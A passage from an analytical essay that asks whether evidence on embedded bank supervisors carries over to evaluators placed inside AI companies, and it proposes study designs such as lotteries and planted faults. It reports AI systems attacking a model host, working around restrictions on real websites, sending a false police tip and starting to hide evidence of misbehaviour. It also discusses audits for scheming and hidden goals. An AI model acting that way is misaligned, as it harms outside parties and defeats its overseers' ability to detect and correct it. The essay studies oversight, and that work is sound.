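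The estimates of economies of scale are also unreliable for the largest banks, because a small difference in α has a large effect over such a wide range of sizes. If α is 0.52, a company with $2.6 trillion in assets needs about 36 times as many hours as one with $2.6 billion to reach the same level of risk. If α is 0.76, it needs about 190 times as many. The formula also assumes that α is the same at every size, so it would miss a point beyond which complexity made supervision much harder.

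A low α could mean that examiners are more productive at large banks, but Eisenbach and colleagues point out that large banks may be safer to begin with, for example because they lend to a wider range of borrowers. Government rescues could also lower the estimate of α, because they prevent some failures at large banks, and the model would attribute the lower failure rate to size.

### When a result carries over to new firms

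A result from one group of firms can apply to another even if the groups differ in many ways. What matters is whether they differ in something that changes the effect. Let X stand for everything that does so. The average effect must be the same in both groups among firms with the same X:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, studied] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, new].

The study must also include firms with every value of X that occurs among the new firms:

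P(studied | X = x) > 0.

If both conditions hold and the treatment is the same, a researcher can calculate the effect for each value of X in the study, then average those effects using the new group's mix of firms.

A researcher can adjust for differences in supervisory ratings between smaller and larger companies because both groups include companies with good and bad ratings. About 15% of companies below $10 billion and 16% of those above it are rated 3 or worse. Ratings matter because, in the model of Eisenbach and colleagues, doubling supervisory hours has almost no effect on the probability of severe stress at a company rated 1, but lowers it by about 8 percentage points at a company rated 3 or worse. Researchers can't make the same adjustment for size, complexity or expected rescue if only the largest firms have the relevant values.

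Suppose closer supervision lowers the yearly chance of serious trouble at smaller banks from 5% to 3%. Suppose also that the largest banks hold 60% of all assets, that all of them are closely supervised, and that 1.5% of them get into serious trouble each year. Nobody knows what that rate would be without close supervision, so the range of possible effects is very wide.

| Assumption about the largest banks | Effect on them (points) | Effect on all banks, weighted by assets (points) |
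| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −98.5 to +1.5 | −59.9 to +0.1 |
| Close supervision never raises risk | −98.5 to 0 | −59.9 to −0.8 |
| It never raises risk, and their risk would at most triple without it | −3 to 0 | −2.6 to −0.8 |
| It lowers their risk by 40%, as at smaller banks | −1 | −1.4 |
| It lowers their risk by 2 points, as at smaller banks | −2 | −2 |

The most extreme values in the first row are absurd, since hardly anyone thinks that every giant bank would be in serious trouble within a year of losing its supervisors. But we reject them by judgment, because data from smaller banks can't rule them out. Even the assumption that the effect is the same at smaller and larger banks has two versions, and one implies twice as large an effect at the largest banks as the other. More data on smaller banks would make the 2-point estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow the range for the largest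 banks.

### Direct evidence on the largest banks

Some studies, including the Portuguese one, look at large banks directly. The Portuguese study avoids much of the common support problem by comparing how the same bank treated zombie firms and healthy ones. It is good evidence that inspectors can change how a country's largest banks treat particular borrowers, but it does not show whether those banks became less likely to fail. The inspections were also special exercises during a crisis rather than the routine work of a resident team.

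The European Central Bank's review of 130 large banks is good evidence that such banks respond to scrutiny, but their sales of risky securities were mostly temporary.

Correia and colleagues cite research by Altavilla and colleagues, who used loan records from several European countries and found that supervision reduced lending to risky firms and increased it to firms that were up to date on their loans. This suggests that supervision can improve the mix of borrowers without simply shrinking credit. But Europe's common supervisor took over the largest banks in 2014 and left smaller ones under national authorities. Comparing the two groups raises the common support problem again, because no bank of the largest size remained under national supervision.

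The American evidence is more indirect. Hirtle and colleagues cite a 2016 speech in which Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued that the Fed's stress tests had led large banks to improve their information and risk management systems. Supervision could plausibly make a giant bank safer this way, but a supervisor's account of the improvements cannot show how much they reduced the chance of failure.

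Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that large companies became slightly safer because the Fed shifted hours toward them after 2008. They calculated this by applying a single value of γ, the effect of hours on the distress score, to companies of every size. The estimate is therefore a prediction based on the assumption that hours have the same effect at large companies as elsewhere, and it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

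## Could a study show whether evaluators inside AI companies reduce risk?

AI companies have started to copy embedded supervision, the form of bank oversight supported by the least evidence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promised outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him saying that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry". Sam Altman, who runs the rival developer OpenAI, made a similar promise that month, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

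The evaluators mainly want to know whether AI models might work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a problem that arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it is an evaluator, but the argument is reasonable. It gives a reason to expect that evaluators inside a company would find more problems, but finding more problems doesn't necessarily make the company safer.

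### What the companies have agreed to

On October 15 Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens the team to resident bank examiners. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

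In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". But METR had the right to tell readers this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

OpenAI named four groups of embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines its terms with those the assessors have published.

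| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only that run |
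| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception | Cannot publish results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask for redactions and a delay before publication. Its September principles for assessors include time to fix problems first (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the company cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. That is an improvement on the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required assessors to get the company's approval before publishing anything.

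Critics say the program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

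In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require the leading developers to accept risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators on their premises. It would also let the government block risky training.

### Why comparing companies would fail

Comparing companies that have embedded evaluators with companies that don't could give a result biased in either direction, because the companies with evaluators volunteered. A company that invites outsiders in may already be more careful than its rivals, which would make evaluators look effective. It may also have just had a bad year. Altman's promise followed the attack on Hugging Face, and incidents at OpenAI could well become rarer even if the evaluators achieve nothing, just as workplace injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year.

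Under a law like the one Amodei proposes, companies would no longer choose whether to have evaluators, but if it applied to every leading developer at once, there would be no comparison group. If the law instead covered six companies, a lottery could give three of them evaluators a year before the others. There are only 20 ways to pick three companies from six, so even if each of those three did better than all of the others, the one-sided p-value would be 5%.

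Comparing Anthropic with itself over time is no easier, because the treatment has no clear start date. METR published its first review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. In March 2026 it published the results of a staff member's three weeks of attacks on the company's internal monitoring. The research for its November report began on August 12, two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

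METR's reviews of Anthropic show how little a before-and-after comparison can establish. In May METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, after spending weeks inside the company, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The earlier criticism may have led Anthropic to write a better report, or METR may have been easier to convince because it had now seen private evidence, which would mean that access changed METR's judgment without changing the company.

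Other safety practices were changing at the same time. Both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. If their models behave better in 2027, the slowdown will be as good an explanation as the evaluators.

Researchers also can't count the outcome that matters most, because no AI company has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that evaluators hope to prevent. If two companies each went ten years without one, that record would still be compatible with a 14% yearly risk at each company.

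### Why more incidents can mean more safety

A researcher might count smaller incidents instead. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

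Anyone who counts published incidents will rank Anthropic below a company that never looked. As with factory faults, the count depends on detection, and here it also depends on how much the company uses its models:

recorded incidents = model runs × incidents per run × share detected and reported.

Suppose that after evaluators arrive, a company runs its models twice as often, each run is half as likely to go wrong, and the share of incidents that are recorded rises from 20% to 50%. Recorded incidents would rise to 2.5 times their old level even though each run had become safer.

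Incident counts also depend on how quickly incidents are discovered. In July a small version of Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the company took two months to detect and report it. A count made in August would have missed the tip. If evaluators shortened such delays, the most recent months in any count would look worse than they used to, even if nothing else had changed.

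Anthropic also responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Six days later, it announced METR's new access. The suspension should nearly eliminate incidents on real websites during evaluations, but a chart of those incidents would make METR's access appear to be the cause of the drop.

AI companies have an advantage over factories and banks because they can keep transcripts of what their models did. A researcher can draw random samples from before and after the evaluators arrived and search both with the same method, whereas a safety inspector can't go back and inspect a factory as it was last year. This may already be practical at OpenAI, where Transluce will have access to many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The comparison would work less well if newer models are better at hiding what they do, and METR warned in October that AI systems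 are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

### What the bank analogy supports

Banking shows that outsiders can work inside a firm for years, see its secrets and get it to change what it does. But the bank studies should not be treated as evidence that embedded evaluators reduce risk, because most of them concern periodic examinations of smaller banks and all of them concern officials with legal powers. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That seems true of the voluntary arrangement, but not of a law that let the government block training. A study of today's evaluators would therefore provide little evidence about what such a law would achieve.

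METR's main power is to publish its findings, which bank examiners mostly cannot do. The closest evidence may therefore be the study of OSHA's press releases, where publicity about one workplace led to fewer violations at others nearby. A public report on one AI company could similarly affect others. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, says that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what is public. If a report on Anthropic also helps OpenAI, comparing the two will understate the benefit. But OSHA's press releases named a firm and a fine, and an evaluator's report that omits its best evidence may put less pressure on companies.

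AI companies choose their evaluators, just as the plants in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. Money is less of a concern than it was in Gujarat, since Transluce takes no payment for its pilot and METR took none from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But an evaluator may still want the company to invite it back, and Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. None of this proves bias, and METR's harsh review in May counts against the simplest version of the charge. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to check the evaluators' work, but it doesn't show what a check would find.

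### Tests that could work

Because there are so few companies, the better tests use evidence from inside them. Two of the five tests in the table have precedents in AI research. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Apollo Research has proposed judging developers against safety claims stated in advance. The other three tests are inferred from research on inspections.

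| Test | Basis | What it would show | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lottery decides which projects get a deep review | Inference from randomized inspections | Whether a review leaves fewer faults in a project | Changes that affect the whole company |
| A lottery decides which reviews start first | Inference from the Italian bank inspections | Effects in the first months | Lasting effects, once every review has started |
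| Someone plants known faults | Marks and colleagues | How many faults of that kind evaluators find | Faults nobody thought of, and whether the company fixes them |
| A second team repeats some reviews | Inference from the backchecks in Gujarat | Whether findings depend on who did the review | Blind spots that both teams share |
| Evaluators fix outcomes in advance | Apollo Research's proposal | Whether a stated claim held up | Dangers that nobody listed |

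A single study could combine the lottery with the second team. Suppose a company has 120 test environments, simulated workplaces where it tries out its models. Half of them have one serious flaw each, such as a gap that lets a model reach a real website. A lottery picks 60 environments for deep review. Later, a second team searches all 120 without knowing which ones the evaluators reviewed, and it finds two-thirds of the remaining flaws.

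| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environments | 60 | 60 |
| Flaws at the start | 30 | 30 |
| Flaws the evaluators find | 20 | 0 |
| Flaws the company then fixes | 15 | 0 |
| Flaws left | 15 | 30 |
| Flaws the second team finds | 10 | 20 |

The evaluators' own log lists 20 flaws in the reviewed environments and none in the others. The second team's results show that review halved the number of flaws.

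This works only if the second team has different blind spots from the first. If it misses the same flaws as the evaluators, it will find 20 flaws in the unreviewed environments but only 5 in the reviewed ones, all of which the company knew about and did not fix. Review would then appear to remove three-quarters of the flaws when it actually removed half. The second team should therefore come from another organization and use its own methods.

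With 60 environments in each group, even this study would have less than a 60% chance of detecting the difference. Reaching 80% would take about 100 in each. The study would also underestimate the benefit if engineers who fixed a flaw in one environment then fixed it everywhere. And it would show only that there were fewer flaws of a certain kind, not how much that reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

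The lottery needs many similar units, so it wouldn't work for some of the planned reviews. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and there is no unreviewed run of that size to compare it with. A lottery is more feasible for Transluce, which will review selected OpenAI evaluations this winter and intends to do a broader assessment in early 2027, the details of which are still open. Transluce and OpenAI could list the evaluations that either considers worth reviewing and draw lots to decide which to review first. If the evaluations reviewed this winter improved more by early 2027 than those still waiting, the review would be the likely reason.

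A study could measure how good the evaluators are by planting faults for them to find. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted faults, along with 18 real ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, there were about 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 real faults, of which they missed about 12. With only 20 planted faults, however, the true detection rate could be from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real faults between 22 and 50. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden goal. The team that failed had less access, which fits the case for embedding evaluators in companies, although one team is very little evidence. A third party should choose the faults, because a company could plant easy ones to make its evaluators look good.

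A second team would be especially useful where the evidence is secret. Readers of METR's November report cannot judge the redacted evidence, but another group with the same access could say whether it supports METR's conclusions. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency toward it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the company would detect any reasoning behind it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines the same four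 areas.

Even with good access, evaluators can find it hard to settle whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it shared Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk was low. A study can't use a threshold as an outcome if the company and its evaluator can reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

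The results can also depend on the method of analysis. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. METR published that range, but an evaluator with a preferred answer could have picked a number from either end. Committing to one method before the results come in would prevent this. METR could do so in a later round of the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, since it designed that assessment of several companies to repeat periodically.

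Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on verification, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate freely and publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. This is a good objection to choosing every outcome now, since a team that only checked a list would miss whatever the list left out. The objection is weaker for a few simple outcomes, such as the share of planted faults that evaluators find and the number of days the company takes to fix a serious problem, because evaluators could commit to those before they start and still spend most of their time looking for problems nobody had predicted.
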